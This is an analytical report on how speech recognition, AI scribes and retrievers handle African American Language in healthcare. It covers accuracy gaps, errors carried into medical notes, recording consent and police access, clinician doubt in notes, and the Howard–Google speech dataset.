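Doctors and nurses also increasingly record their conversations with patients, and the transcripts are meant to help the patients. The most detailed evidence on how well automatic transcription works for Black patients comes from home visits in New York City. In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) tested four automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems on visits by nurses from VNS Health, a large nonprofit home-care organisation. Better transcripts could make medical records more complete, since earlier research found that up to half of the risk factors discussed in such visits never reached the record.

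### Ten patients and four systems

The project recorded 47 patients, and the paper's abstract describes its sample as 16 Black and 19 white patients from that group. The accuracy test used only ten of these 35, five Black and five white. The researchers chose long recordings with little background noise in which the patient talked a lot. All 860 utterances in the results come from those ten patients, 475 from the Black patients and 385 from the white.

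Two research assistants with healthcare experience wrote out every word, including each "um". Outside transcription services had a word error rate (WER) of 14%, which the researchers considered too high for reference transcripts.

| System | Median WER, Black patients | Median WER, white patients | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Transcribe (general) | 50% | 33% | 0.016 |
| Amazon Transcribe Medical | 54% | 37% | 0.0012 |
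| OpenAI's Whisper | 75% | 72% | 0.66 |

The P value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large by chance if the system were equally accurate for both groups. The fourth system, Meta's Wav2Vec 2.0, had a median WER of 91%, so the researchers left it out of the comparison. Whisper had no significant gap only because it was inaccurate for both groups.

The medians seem to be across utterances, so a one-word answer counts as much as a long story. Amazon's software probably got fewer than half of the Black patients' words wrong, even though its median error rate for them was 50%, because it did better on long utterances, which contain most of the words.

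The P values make the gap look more certain than it is. The test appears to have treated each utterance as independent, but the 475 utterances came from only five people, so they provide much less evidence than the same number from 475 people would. One patient with a soft voice or a badly placed microphone could have shifted the result for the whole group.

Zolnoori and colleagues also used race as a proxy for dialect. They cite an estimate that nearly 80% of Black Americans speak AAL, but they didn't report whether these five patients did, or which AAL features they used. Many Black New Yorkers come from Caribbean families and speak other varieties of English. The patients were also mostly older people who needed care at home, and illness can affect speech.

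The direction of the gap is still believable because it matches the larger 2020 test, in which five companies' systems also made far more errors on Black speakers. The size of the gap for AAL-speaking patients in general is much less certain.

### Which words the software lost

Error rates were highest for short answers. Amazon's general service had an average WER of 86% on utterances of fewer than five words, 51% on those of five to 11 words and 37% on longer ones. Short answers did worse mainly because the software assigned the words to the wrong speaker, often when people talked quickly or over each other. If a nurse asks about chest pain and the software assigns the patient's "no" to the nurse, the patient's answer is missing and its WER is 100%, even though the software transcribed the word correctly.

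This probably doesn't explain the racial gap, because the average utterance was about 13 words long in both groups. The study's microphones stored each speaker on a separate channel, so a clinic with similar equipment could transcribe the channels separately and avoid many of these mistakes without needing AAL data.

Speech recognition systems can also fail on sounds that aren't quite words, such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which patients use to answer yes or no. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) describes a study in which systems from Google and Amazon failed on such sounds more than 90% of the time.

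The New York patients mentioned 21 medical names, such as Tylenol and Xanax. Amazon's general service missed 13 of them and its medical service missed 10. The medical service did worse than the general one on other names and on patients' speech overall, which Zolnoori and colleagues attribute to its training on the language of health professionals. Error rates on names were higher for white patients, unlike those on most other measures.

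The study also counted words by category to see whether transcripts kept the tone of what patients said. The general service's transcripts of Black patients had too many words expressing emotion and too few negatives. A word count can't show whether the missing negatives were harmless or dangerous. Changing "I don't have no pain" to "I don't have pain" would drop a negative but keep the meaning, while changing "I ain't dizzy" to "I'm dizzy" would reverse it.

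Amazon's general service also got the filler words wrong in 84 of the 146 utterances that had them, and added fillers to 77 that had none. Fillers rarely matter in a medical note, but researchers use them as signs of cognitive decline. It's unclear which group these errors affected more, because the paper reports higher error rates for Black patients in its results but better performance for them in its discussion.

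### How a recording becomes a medical note

An AI scribe records a visit, transcribes it and drafts the medical note, so few clinicians read the raw transcript. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* describes the usual stages. Speech recognition turns the audio into text, and other software identifies which words are the clinician's and which are the patient's. A language model then drafts the note from the transcript, and the clinician edits and signs it.

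The later stages can correct a recogniser's mistakes. Zolnoori and colleagues illustrate WER with a transcript that has "coffee" for "cough" and "just" for "chest". A good language model would very likely guess the right words, because the wrong ones make no sense in context. *Accents Still Confuse AI* found that Whisper made more errors with non-native English speakers and that OpenAI's GPT-4o recovered the lost accuracy by correcting the transcripts. However, *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* (Alabbad and Alhoshan, 2026) describes a study in which the same approach reduced errors for accented English but didn't consistently close the gap between regions.

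Drafting a note from a transcript can also hide a mistake. Suppose a patient says "I BIN took my pills", meaning she took them a good while ago. The transcript has "I been took my pills", and the draft says "Patient has been taking her pills". The doctor wanted to know whether she had taken today's dose, but the note describes a habit. Someone reading the transcript might have noticed the odd wording and checked it, but the draft reads normally.

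*Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) cites a finding that scribes' transcripts had an average of 13.9 errors per note and that 19.5% of these errors, or almost three per note, remained in the drafted note. The remaining errors are probably the more plausible ones, and misread AAL grammar often produces plausible English.

An AI scribe can turn missing words into a false statement. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, staged five medical visits in Spanish and English and had the interpreter make 20 deliberate mistakes. Two commercial scribes carried 55% and 60% of the mistakes into their notes. For the ten mistakes made in interpreting patients' speech, the figures were 80% and 100%. In one visit, the interpreter left out the patient's statement that he didn't hear well and mentioned only the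 ringing in his ear. One scribe then wrote that he had "no other hearing problems".

The experiment was small and didn't involve AAL, but the same thing could happen when a recogniser drops part of what an AAL speaker says. One scribe recovered a mention of a child's wheezing that the interpreter had left out, apparently from the original Spanish on the recording. AAL speakers might be worse off in this respect, because the language model usually has no second version to check when the recogniser misses something an English-speaking patient says.

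The clinician is the best safeguard against errors in the draft note because they were in the room, provided they understood the patient and read the draft carefully. After they sign the note, any remaining error can spread. A presentation published by the National Academies warns that the next AI summary will draw on the old note and treat its mistake as confirmed history. Several later notes may then appear to confirm something the patient never said.

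### How good scribes are, and for whom

About 30% of physician practices were using AI scribes by September 2025, according to Columbia Nursing's *Health Care's Rush to AI Scribes Risks Patient Safety, Researchers Warn*. Many scribes count as administrative tools rather than medical devices, so the US Food and Drug Administration doesn't review them.

The evidence on the quality of AI scribes' notes is mixed. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five staged visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters, who didn't know who had written each note, scored the human notes higher in all five cases, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Two of the cases included non-English accents, The Hospitalist reports. The clinicians may have written better notes than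 usual, since they knew they were in a study and had no patients waiting.

AI scribes have done better in real visits. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes from an outpatient clinic averaged 37.06 out of 40 and clinicians' notes 34.6, based on 18 pairs. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison across 710 emergency visits in which AI notes were about as good as human scribes' notes for adults and worse for children. Averages like these could easily hide a problem for AAL speakers, because a note can be thorough and well organised and still get the patient's main complaint wrong.

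No published study seems to have tested an AI scribe's notes on AAL speakers. The nearest is a British experiment by Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026), which *Clinical AI scribes face speech variability test* summarises. They kept the wording of five consultations the same and varied the accent, using American, Chinese, Indian, Irish, Scottish and Nigerian voices. Across 70 consultations, the scribe's errors didn't differ significantly by accent. This is encouraging about pronunciation, but the experiment couldn't test differences in grammar because every speaker used the same script. AAL features such as habitual "be" and stressed "BIN" change the words or their meaning. Even with the wording fixed, the transcripts had some errors in final sounds that mark negation, such as the one that distinguishes "can't" from "can".

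*Ambient scribe in general practice* found no difference in summary quality by patients' age, background or education, though quality fell when patients switched languages during a visit. *Beyond Time Saved* reports that most other evaluations have covered English-speaking patients in straightforward visits. Alabbad and Alhoshan reviewed 19 studies of medical speech recognition combined with language models and found that researchers rarely tested fairness systematically.

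Maxim Topaz, a co-author of the New York study, told Medical Economics (2025) that clinics should compare a varied sample of notes with what people said, and track accuracy by patient group. In *Listening to Users when Auditing Medical AI Scribes*, Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026) call for regular audits that use speech from a representative range of patients and better measures than WER. Audits of AAL speech would need to include reviewers who speak AAL, since someone who misunderstands the recording will approve the same mistake in the note.

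Audits and better training require recordings of AAL-speaking patients with correct transcripts, which are hard to share. Zolnoori and colleagues published their code, but their ethics approval doesn't allow them to release the data publicly. This restriction protects ten patients' medical conversations, but it also prevents outside developers from using the recordings to improve recognition of AAL.

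### The same software transcribes prison calls

Amazon's general transcription service, the most accurate of the four in New York, also transcribes prison calls for LeoTech's Verus. LeoTech still named the service on its product page in late 2026, and Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior* described the same arrangement in August. An improvement meant for home-care nurses could therefore also reach prison investigators.

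Amazon could perhaps limit the surveillance risk. It offers medical transcription through a separate interface, according to AWS's *Amazon Transcribe Features*. A university that gave Amazon recordings of AAL-speaking patients could require it to use them only for the medical service. For this to work, Amazon would have to keep its medical and general models separate and refuse to sell the medical one for surveillance. It would also have to make the medical service much better at transcribing patients, because a clinic choosing by accuracy in 2024 would have picked the general service.

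Clinics can also use speech recognition systems other than Amazon's. About half of the 19 studies that Alabbad and Alhoshan reviewed used Whisper, which anyone can download. A clinic can run Whisper on its own computers, so the audio never has to leave the building. But if researchers trained Whisper on AAL and published the improved version, a police department could also run it privately, and no company could deny it access.

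Many commercial scribes may use neither system, and vendors don't always say what they use. The New York study tested Amazon's software for research and doesn't show that VNS Health's nurses rely on it for notes. Any improvement to a general recogniser could therefore be used in both clinics and prisons, but nobody seems to have measured how common this overlap is.

### Who keeps the recordings

A recording captures everything said in a visit, most of which a handwritten note would leave out. It includes relatives' voices and anything the doctor would have chosen not to write down. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that mental health providers increasingly record sessions, which worries patients and practitioners.

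It is good practice for clinics to ask patients before recording a visit. CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026), written for California clinics, includes a script for telling patients that recording is "completely optional" and won't affect their care. It also tells clinics to sign a privacy contract with the scribe's vendor, since the vendor will handle health information.

Several lawsuits claim that this isn't what happened, and at least three of them involve Abridge, a large scribe company:

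- Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego in November 2025. He says he learned of the recording only when he read the AI-generated notes. According to Glacis' *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*, the clinic told him that the audio would stay on the vendor's servers for about 30 days and that it couldn't delete it sooner.
- Patients of Sutter Health and MemorialCare sued in April 2026 over recordings they say they never agreed to, as reported in Ars Technica's *Californians sue over AI tool that records doctor visits* (2026).
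- A parent sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, alleging that Abridge used families' conversations to improve its products. The hospital "strongly" disputes the allegations, according to Van Alstin, in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*.

According to Fisher Phillips' *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* (2025), the plaintiffs in the Sharp case argue that capturing the audio and sending it outside the organisation is eavesdropping, even if no person at the vendor listens. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a similar claim under Pennsylvania law.

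The Dayton allegation poses a problem for anyone who wants scribes to understand AAL, because training on real visits is probably one of the quickest ways to get there. The recordings contain the kind of speech that web text lacks. But families who weren't told about the training had no chance to weigh that benefit against the loss of privacy. Asking permission for training separately from permission for the note would give them that choice. However, patients with the most reason to distrust hospitals or the police might refuse most often, and the software would then learn least from them.

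Patients may not be able to get recordings of their visits. AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington State judge ruled in 2026 that audio from the exam room is for administrative purposes, much like handwritten notes, and that patients have no right to it. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* says the dispute began when a patient tried to get the recording of a telehealth visit. If other courts agree, an AAL speaker who finds a mistake in a note may be unable to prove it, even if the vendor still has the audio.

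Deleting recordings quickly would keep them away from police and hackers, but it would also destroy the only evidence of what the patient said. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the audio for a few weeks so the patient can read the note and listen to the recording, then delete the audio unless the patient objects to something.

### When police can get recordings and notes

The federal health privacy rule, issued under a law called HIPAA, lets clinics give information to police without the patient's permission in many situations. The table lists the main ones, from eCFR's *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree* and a summary by HHS, the US health department.

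| Situation | What the clinic may disclose |
|---|---|
| Court order, warrant or grand jury subpoena | Whatever the order or subpoena covers |
| Written demand from an agency, without a judge | Relevant information, if the demand is specific and anonymous data wouldn't do |
| Search for a suspect, witness or missing person | A short list of facts, such as name, address, type of injury and physical description |
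| Crime on the clinic's premises | Information the clinic believes in good faith is evidence of the crime |
| Serious and imminent threat to someone | Information for an official who can reasonably prevent or lessen the threat |
| Patient in custody | Information that officials say they need for care, safety or the good order of the facility |

These exceptions permit disclosure but don't by themselves require it, so a clinic can refuse unless a court order or another law compels disclosure. When disclosure is optional, the clinic should share only the minimum necessary, but it can rely on the officer's statement of what that minimum is when doing so is reasonable.

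Police could already obtain medical notes, but AI scribes add recordings, which are much more revealing. If a patient asks whether cannabis is causing her symptoms, her doctor might write only a discreet line in the notes, while the recording would include her describing her drug use in her own voice. Investigators could also use the recording as a voice sample to search prison calls. Recordings aren't on the short list of facts that a clinic may give police who are looking for a suspect, but police could get one with a warrant. No case of police obtaining an AI scribe's recording seems to have become public.

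Better comprehension of AAL probably adds little to this risk, which comes mostly from making and keeping the recordings. An officer with a warrant for one recording can listen to it or ask someone who speaks AAL to listen. Comprehension would matter more if an agency had thousands of recordings to search, but the rule makes that many harder to obtain because it requires an agency's demand to be specific.

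Poor comprehension can also create false evidence. If scribe software attributes a doctor's question about cocaine to the patient, the note may contain an admission that the patient never made. A police officer who gets the note after the audio is gone would have no way to tell that the admission is false. Accurate software protects the patient in this case, as it does with court transcripts.

The protection is weakest in prison, where the same institution may provide a person's medical care and monitor their calls. LEO Technologies now sells a dashboard called Verus ION that combines calls, video and financial transactions with "healthcare records", according to *The Verus Platform* (Coulter, 2026), an article the company paid for. The privacy rule has a broad exception for people in custody, so a prison could plausibly argue that it needs medical information in the dashboard for security.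 It's unclear whether any prison has connected its medical files to the dashboard, or whether those files include recordings of visits. Prisoners who suspect that the dashboard includes such recordings might reasonably tell the nurse less.

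## Pain in the medical record

An accurate transcript helps patients only if it leads to better care. Deas and colleagues give the example of emergency-room notes that convey African American patients' pain more fully. For better care to follow, the patient has to describe the pain, a clinician has to understand and believe the description, someone has to record it properly, and whoever reads the note has to treat the pain. Improving a model's comprehension of African American Language mainly helps with understanding the description and with some of the recording. A failure at any other step can still leave the patient with worse care, even if the transcript is accurate.

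### The paper behind the claim

Deas and colleagues cited *Practice Recommendations for Pain Assessment by Self-Report with African American Older Adults*, by Booker, Pasero and Herr (2015), a paper for nurses. Booker and colleagues argue that differences in language, cultural beliefs and practices affect how older African Americans report and express pain, and that clinicians have had little research to guide them. They recommend ways to account for these differences when assessing pain from patients' own reports.

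This supports the idea that a patient's wording matters and that a nurse can miss what it means, but it supports the claim about emergency-room notes much less. The paper's abstract covers pain assessment in older adults and doesn't mention emergency rooms or written notes. It also attributes poor pain management to patients, providers and the health system, so language is only one of several causes.

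Evans, Bazargan and colleagues (2019), in *Pain Intensity among Community-Dwelling African American Older Adults*, cite research showing that African Americans are at greater risk of intense and disabling pain than white people but get less treatment for it. They also cite evidence that some medical students hold false beliefs about biological differences between Black and white people, which distort how they judge and treat pain. A doctor with such beliefs could understand everything a patient said and still undertreat their pain.

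A survey asked 740 African Americans aged 55 or over in South Los Angeles to rate 22 kinds of pain, such as throbbing, gnawing and stabbing, from 0 to 10. Because the questionnaire supplied the words, interviewers didn't have to interpret the participants' own. But the ratings don't show when the pain began, which an AAL speaker can convey with a stressed "BIN".

Patients may also change how they speak to avoid being misunderstood. Lee, Chang and Yang (2025), in *Enhancing Patient-Physician Communication*, describe a study in which Black adults aged 50 to 89 in Chicago and Detroit asked Google Home for health information. The device handled their speech so badly that they had to switch to more standard English, which was slow and took effort. Switching may be even harder for someone in severe pain.

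### Whether clinicians believe what they hear

*Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of doubt in medical notes. It covers 13,065,081 notes that 12,027 clinicians wrote about 1.5 million patients between 2016 and 2023. The notes came from emergency medicine, internal medicine, surgery, and obstetrics and gynaecology at five hospitals and a network of clinics in the mid-Atlantic US.

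The researchers looked for two kinds of doubt. Words like "claims", "insists" and "adamant" can suggest that a patient is lying, as in "claiming that Tylenol does not work for her". Phrases like "poor historian" suggest that a patient can't give a reliable account of their illness. A word search would make mistakes, because "insists" expresses doubt in "he insists he has stopped drinking" but not in "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist". So reviewers labelled 2,337 excerpts by hand, and the team used them to build a classifier that was right 92% of the time.

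It found doubt in about 1.1% of notes about Black patients and 0.7% of notes about white patients. The table gives odds ratios adjusted for age, gender, insurance, use of an interpreter, substance use disorder, severe mental illness, type of clinician and department. An event with probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$. When $p$ is this small, an odds ratio of 1.5 means the event is about 50% more likely.

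| Wording in the note, compared with notes about white patients | Black patients | Hispanic patients | Asian patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the patient's honesty | 1.16 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Doubts the patient's ability to give a history | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Praises the patient's ability to give a history | 0.82 | 0.95 (not significant) | 1.30 |

For Black patients, the adjusted odds ratio for either kind of doubt was 1.29, or roughly two extra notes in every thousand. This small difference can still matter because Black patients had almost ten notes each on average, and later clinicians may read a note expressing doubt years after it was written. Before adjustment for diagnoses, department and type of clinician, the ratio was 1.46. The adjustment may hide some of the gap. If clinicians are quicker to diagnose substance use disorder in Black patients, adjusting for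 that diagnosis removes some of the bias the study was trying to measure.

Accusations of drug seeking, probably the kind of doubt most relevant to pain, were less common in notes about Black patients than in notes about other patients. Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians avoid this language for Black patients because they know the stereotype. That may be right, but the notes can't show why a clinician left a phrase out.

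The gap was largest for doubts about the patient's ability to give a history, and clinicians' trouble understanding patients could be part of the cause. Beach and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may write "poor historian" when they themselves failed to get a good history. A doctor who asks when the pain started and doesn't understand the answer "it BIN hurting" might well blame the patient.

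The results for Hispanic patients fit this explanation. About 41% of their notes involved an interpreter, and clinicians doubted their histories more often than those of white patients but doubted their honesty less often. The results for Asian patients fit less well, because about 14% of their notes involved an interpreter, yet clinicians were no more likely to doubt their histories than those of white patients.

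Both kinds of doubt were more common in notes about Black patients. Misunderstanding is a less natural explanation for writing that a patient "claims" to be in pain, unless the misunderstanding made the patient's story seem inconsistent. The researchers had the notes but no recordings of what patients said, and they didn't know which patients spoke AAL, so they couldn't tell how much of the gap came from misunderstanding and how much from disbelief.

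Doctors can also express doubt less directly. *Testimonial Injustice* (2021), an earlier study led by Beach, examined 9,251 notes by 165 doctors at one clinic. Compared with notes about white patients, notes about Black patients had 1.48 times the odds of containing a quote from the patient and 1.25 times the odds of containing a word such as "claims". They also had more "evidentials", which report a symptom as something the patient said ("she says she has a headache") instead of as a fact ("she has a headache").

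Quotations and evidentials are weaker evidence of disbelief, and Beach and colleagues left them out of the larger study because doctors often use them without meaning to express doubt. How much doubt a study finds depends heavily on how it defines doubt. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, a study of 54,936 hospital admission notes, used a broader definition and found doubt in most notes, and more often in notes about Black patients. But the paper points out that doctors have written that patients "complain" of or "deny" symptoms for nearly 200 years, and may not think of these words as disparaging.

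A note can also omit pain. *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine* analyzed 1.8 million critical-care records and concluded from their wording that doctors paid less attention to the negative experiences of Black patients than to those of white patients. Deas and colleagues had a similar concern. However, many critical-care patients are too ill to say much, so misunderstood AAL is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference.

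### How a note changes treatment

*Do Words Matter?* (Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the wording of a note affects how the next clinician treats a patient's pain. The study randomly assigned medical students and residents (doctors in training) one of two notes about the same invented patient. HealthDay (2018) reports that 413 people took part, a response rate of 54%. The table shows some of the differences between the notes, taken from ECRI's *Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records* and *Beyond Words*, an article for people who teach medical students.

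| Stigmatising note | Neutral note |
|---|---|
| Called him "narcotic dependent" | Described his pain medication in clinical terms |
| "stating he has 10/10 pain" | "with 10/10 pain" |
| Quoted him as having "pain up in my arms and legs" | Paraphrased his description of the pain |
| Mentioned that his girlfriend was sitting on his bed with her shoes on | Mentioned only that she was there |

Trainees who read the stigmatising note scored 20.3 for their attitude to the patient, compared with 25.1 for those who read the neutral one (higher is more positive). They also chose less aggressive pain treatment, with an average score of 4.7 against 5.3. These figures are from the *Correction to* the paper (2019). Even trainees who recognised the language as stigmatising tended to think worse of the patient and treat his pain less aggressively, according to CPSO, which regulates doctors in Ontario.

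The experiment shows that wording can affect treatment decisions, at least when trainees respond to a written case. It can't show which words mattered because the notes differed in so many ways, though "narcotic dependent" may account for most of the effect.

Two of the differences, however, count against the idea that better comprehension would fix the problem. "Ten out of ten" needs no translation from AAL, yet the stigmatising note cast doubt on it by adding "stating". Only that note quoted the patient's own words. Word-for-word quotation would protect a suspect in a police report, but if an AI scribe that understood AAL perfectly quoted a patient exactly, the next doctor might take the pain less seriously as a result.

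A better note would describe the pain in plain clinical terms, including where it is, how bad it is, when it began, and whether it comes and goes. The patient's exact words could stay in the transcript for anyone who wants to check. Comprehension matters most in writing this description, because software that can't interpret "my chest be hurting" can only quote it or guess at its meaning.

Beach and colleagues suggest programming AI note-writing tools to avoid phrases like "poor historian". Developers could do this now without any AAL data. Clinicians sometimes have good reason to doubt a patient's account, and Beach and colleagues don't object to their recording that. When a patient couldn't explain something, they recommend a specific statement such as "patient is uncertain of some details". Avoiding vague insults wouldn't change what the treating doctor believes, but it would stop the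 software from passing them on to everyone who reads the note later.

There is little evidence from emergency rooms. *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* cites a survey of 655 emergency doctors. Those who called people with sickle cell disease "sicklers" tended to have more negative attitudes towards them, and doctors with such attitudes followed pain-treatment guidelines less closely. These findings concern doctors' attitudes and don't involve the patients' dialect.

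Software can have a similar problem. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave language models real emergency-room records and asked how urgent each case was. They changed only the patient's stated sex and race, producing 2,280 versions of the records. The models' answers differed by sex, more so in some racial groups than in others. Because the symptoms were identical in every version of a record, better comprehension of AAL couldn't have removed this difference. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, are now old.

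### Searching for health answers in AAL

None of the studies of clinical notes used AAL text. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, by Tang, Deas and colleagues (September 2026), does use AAL text, but it studies people looking up their symptoms rather than clinicians writing notes. It therefore tests whether software can interpret the words of a patient who hasn't yet seen a doctor.

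The researchers tested six retrievers, systems that search a collection of documents for the ones most relevant to a question. Five turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and look for similar lists. The sixth, BM25, mostly matches words. Chatbots often use retrievers to find material before they answer, so a bad search can lead to a bad answer.

Each retriever had to find a doctor's original reply to a patient's question among 112,165 replies from HealthCareMagic, a website where doctors answer health questions. The measure was mean reciprocal rank (MRR):

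$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions and $r_i$ is the position of the correct reply in the results for question $i$. A correct reply scores 1 in first place, 0.5 in second, and 0.1 in tenth.

Tang and colleagues compared AAL and WME questions in two ways. First, they used software to rewrite each of 4,999 WME questions in AAL three times, producing 14,997 synthetic questions. Second, they used a classifier to find 647 real questions with features of AAL and compared them with 659 real questions in WME. They also had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini translate the 647 questions into WME to see whether that helped.

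| Retriever | WME advantage, synthetic AAL | WME advantage, real questions | Gain from translating the real AAL questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.034 (not significant) | 0.032 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.051 | 0.091 | 0.044 |
| BM25 | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.023 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.000 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.027 | 0.062 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.077 | −0.005 |

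All six retrievers ranked the right reply lower for AAL questions in both comparisons. The gaps are modest. A gap of 0.05 would result if the right reply slipped from first place to second for one AAL question in ten. A person scrolling through the results might hardly notice, but a chatbot that uses only the top result would miss the right reply.

### How natural the AAL was

Much of the synthetic AAL doesn't look like anything a person would write. One question begins "Hi docta, how might can that renal functions be monitored". In another, "I have a problem with my gum" became "She have a problem with for me gum", which changes who the patient is. The software also changed "I'm" to "Shems". AAL speakers had checked the two rewriting methods on other kinds of text, but nobody checked them on health questions.

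Tang and colleagues acknowledge that such errors probably inflate the gap. The errors also weaken the paper's evidence that retrievers detect dialect beyond individual words. A simple classifier using the retrievers' internal numbers could tell the synthetic AAL from WME almost perfectly (an F1 of about 99%), but this is much less surprising with garbled text than it would be with real AAL.

The real questions avoid this problem, but they may not all be AAL. The classifier that picked them seems to be the same tweet-based one that flagged many web pages without identifiable AAL in Deas, Vente and colleagues' study. In this study, its AAL set originally included "zzxczxc" and "thtr", which the researchers removed. They kept "bipolar type 2 can be cure?", which someone still learning English could easily have written. Nobody appears to have asked AAL speakers whether the 647 questions were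 AAL.

The two sets of real questions also differed in content. Words such as "she", "periods" and "baby" were among the most distinctive of the AAL set, so it probably had more questions about women's and children's health. The AAL set also had some very short questions, which give a retriever less information in any dialect. The one about bipolar disorder has 27 characters, while the shortest WME question has 119.

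The translation test is the most informative part of the study because it compares each AAL question with its own translation. For OpenAI's, Octen's and Qwen's retrievers, translation made no measurable difference. Tang and colleagues present this as a failed fix, but it also suggests that dialect wasn't the main reason these three did worse on the real AAL questions. Topic and length may matter more. GPT-5 mini may also have lost medical details while translating, which would hide a real benefit of translation.

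For the other three retrievers, translation closed about half to nearly all of the gap. Some of that gain may come from fixing typing errors, but dialect probably causes part of the problem. Since Qwen's and Octen's retrievers are free to download and didn't need the translation, switching retrievers might help a developer more than collecting more AAL.

A lower rank doesn't always leave the patient worse off either, because the study counts the original doctor's reply as the right answer whatever its quality. In one example, someone asks about a lump below a girl's rib, and the "right" reply suggests a third nipple or a change due to puberty. The study didn't check whether the replies that ranked above it were worse.

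### Simulated patients

Lee and colleagues asked language models to play patients who speak AAL, partly in the hope of training clinicians to understand such patients. They gave GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 six practice cases from the US medical licensing exam, including one about a man with acute chest pain. The models answered six routine questions per case, such as "What brings you in today?", which gave 36 answers for each version of the instructions.

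Neither model used any AAL features in the version that didn't mention race or dialect. The table gives the average number of features per answer for the other three versions.

| Instruction | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Speak as many African Americans do | 8.3 | 11.5 |
| Use features from a list of 37 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Both | 9.8 | 16.1 |

Using more AAL features doesn't make a patient more realistic. Real AAL speakers often go several turns without any, so an average of 16 per answer sounds more like a caricature. The models also overused "doc" for the doctor, 55 times for GPT-4 and 112 for Llama. Both models dropped more sounds, as in "havin'", when the prompt mentioned African Americans than when it only listed the features. Lee and colleagues attribute this to stereotypes in the training data.

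An African American nurse helped write the guidelines for counting features, but two language-technology researchers did the counting. The study measures production but provides almost no evidence about comprehension, because it didn't test whether a doctor or a scribe could understand the answers. It also didn't have AAL speakers rate how natural the answers were.

A patient simulated by Llama said, "I been havin' this real bad chest pain, doc." The text doesn't show whether "been" is stressed, so the pain could have begun this morning or long ago. A good test would need to show the stress. Training clinicians or software on text like this could teach them to recognise AAL without teaching them to hear the difference between stressed and unstressed "been".

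### What comprehension could mend

The case for better comprehension is strongest at the step where a clinician or software interprets what the patient says. If the note records the timing of the pain correctly, the next doctor doesn't have to ask again. Fewer patients might also be described as "poor historians", which is plausible but unproven because the studies of notes never compared the notes with patients' speech.

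Better comprehension won't correct a doctor's false beliefs about Black people's bodies, or make a doctor who understood a pain rating of "ten out of ten" act on it. Hospitals can address this disbelief without a dataset that police could also use. They can train staff, check whether Black and white patients with similar injuries get similar pain relief, and set their scribe software not to write that a patient "claims" to be in pain.

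Researchers could test the claim about emergency-room notes directly. With patients' permission, they could record visits and have AAL speakers list everything each patient said about pain. They could then count how much of it reached notes drafted by two versions of a scribe, one with extra training on AAL and one without. As in Goddu and colleagues' experiment, they could also randomly assign clinicians to read one set of notes or the other and compare the treatment they chose. If the extra training got more of what patients said about pain into the notes but treatment stayed the same, the remaining problem would lie with the clinicians reading them.

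## The Howard University and Google speech dataset, and whether licence limits hold

The New York researchers can't release their recordings of patients. An alternative is to record people who agree from the start to help train speech software. Project Elevate Black Voices collected over 600 hours of speech this way from more than 530 African Americans in 32 states. Google paid for the work. Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, D.C., ran the collection, owns the recordings and decides who else can have them.

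### Collecting the speech

Google couldn't get enough natural AAL from its own products. According to *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* (Heldreth, 2023), many Black users had learned to switch to more standard English when they talked to a device, and privacy policies limited what the company could collect. Courtney Heldreth, a Google researcher, started the project with Gloria Washington, a computer scientist at Howard.

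The team began sending phone surveys in the summer of 2023. For example, they asked people what they would call a bowl of shrimp and grits and how they would complete "I wish a person ____", according to The Hilltop's *Google and Howard pair up to tackle racial disparities*. The researchers also held eight events around the country, where local Black panelists discussed culture and AI. They then invited the audience to answer ten questions aloud every day for three weeks, according to Howard University's *Howard Researcher Lucretia Williams and Industry Partners Explore Artificial Intelligence’s Bias*. Participants received up to $599 each, and a Black-owned company transcribed the recordings, according to Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025).

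If everyone answered every question, the average answer lasted about 20 seconds. Short, casual answers suit a voice assistant better than a clinic, where people interrupt each other and may describe their pain at length. Even so, the Howard collection is large for AAL, with nearly four times as many hours as CORAAL and more than twice as many people. CORAAL has about 159.5 hours from 222 main speakers, according to *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026).

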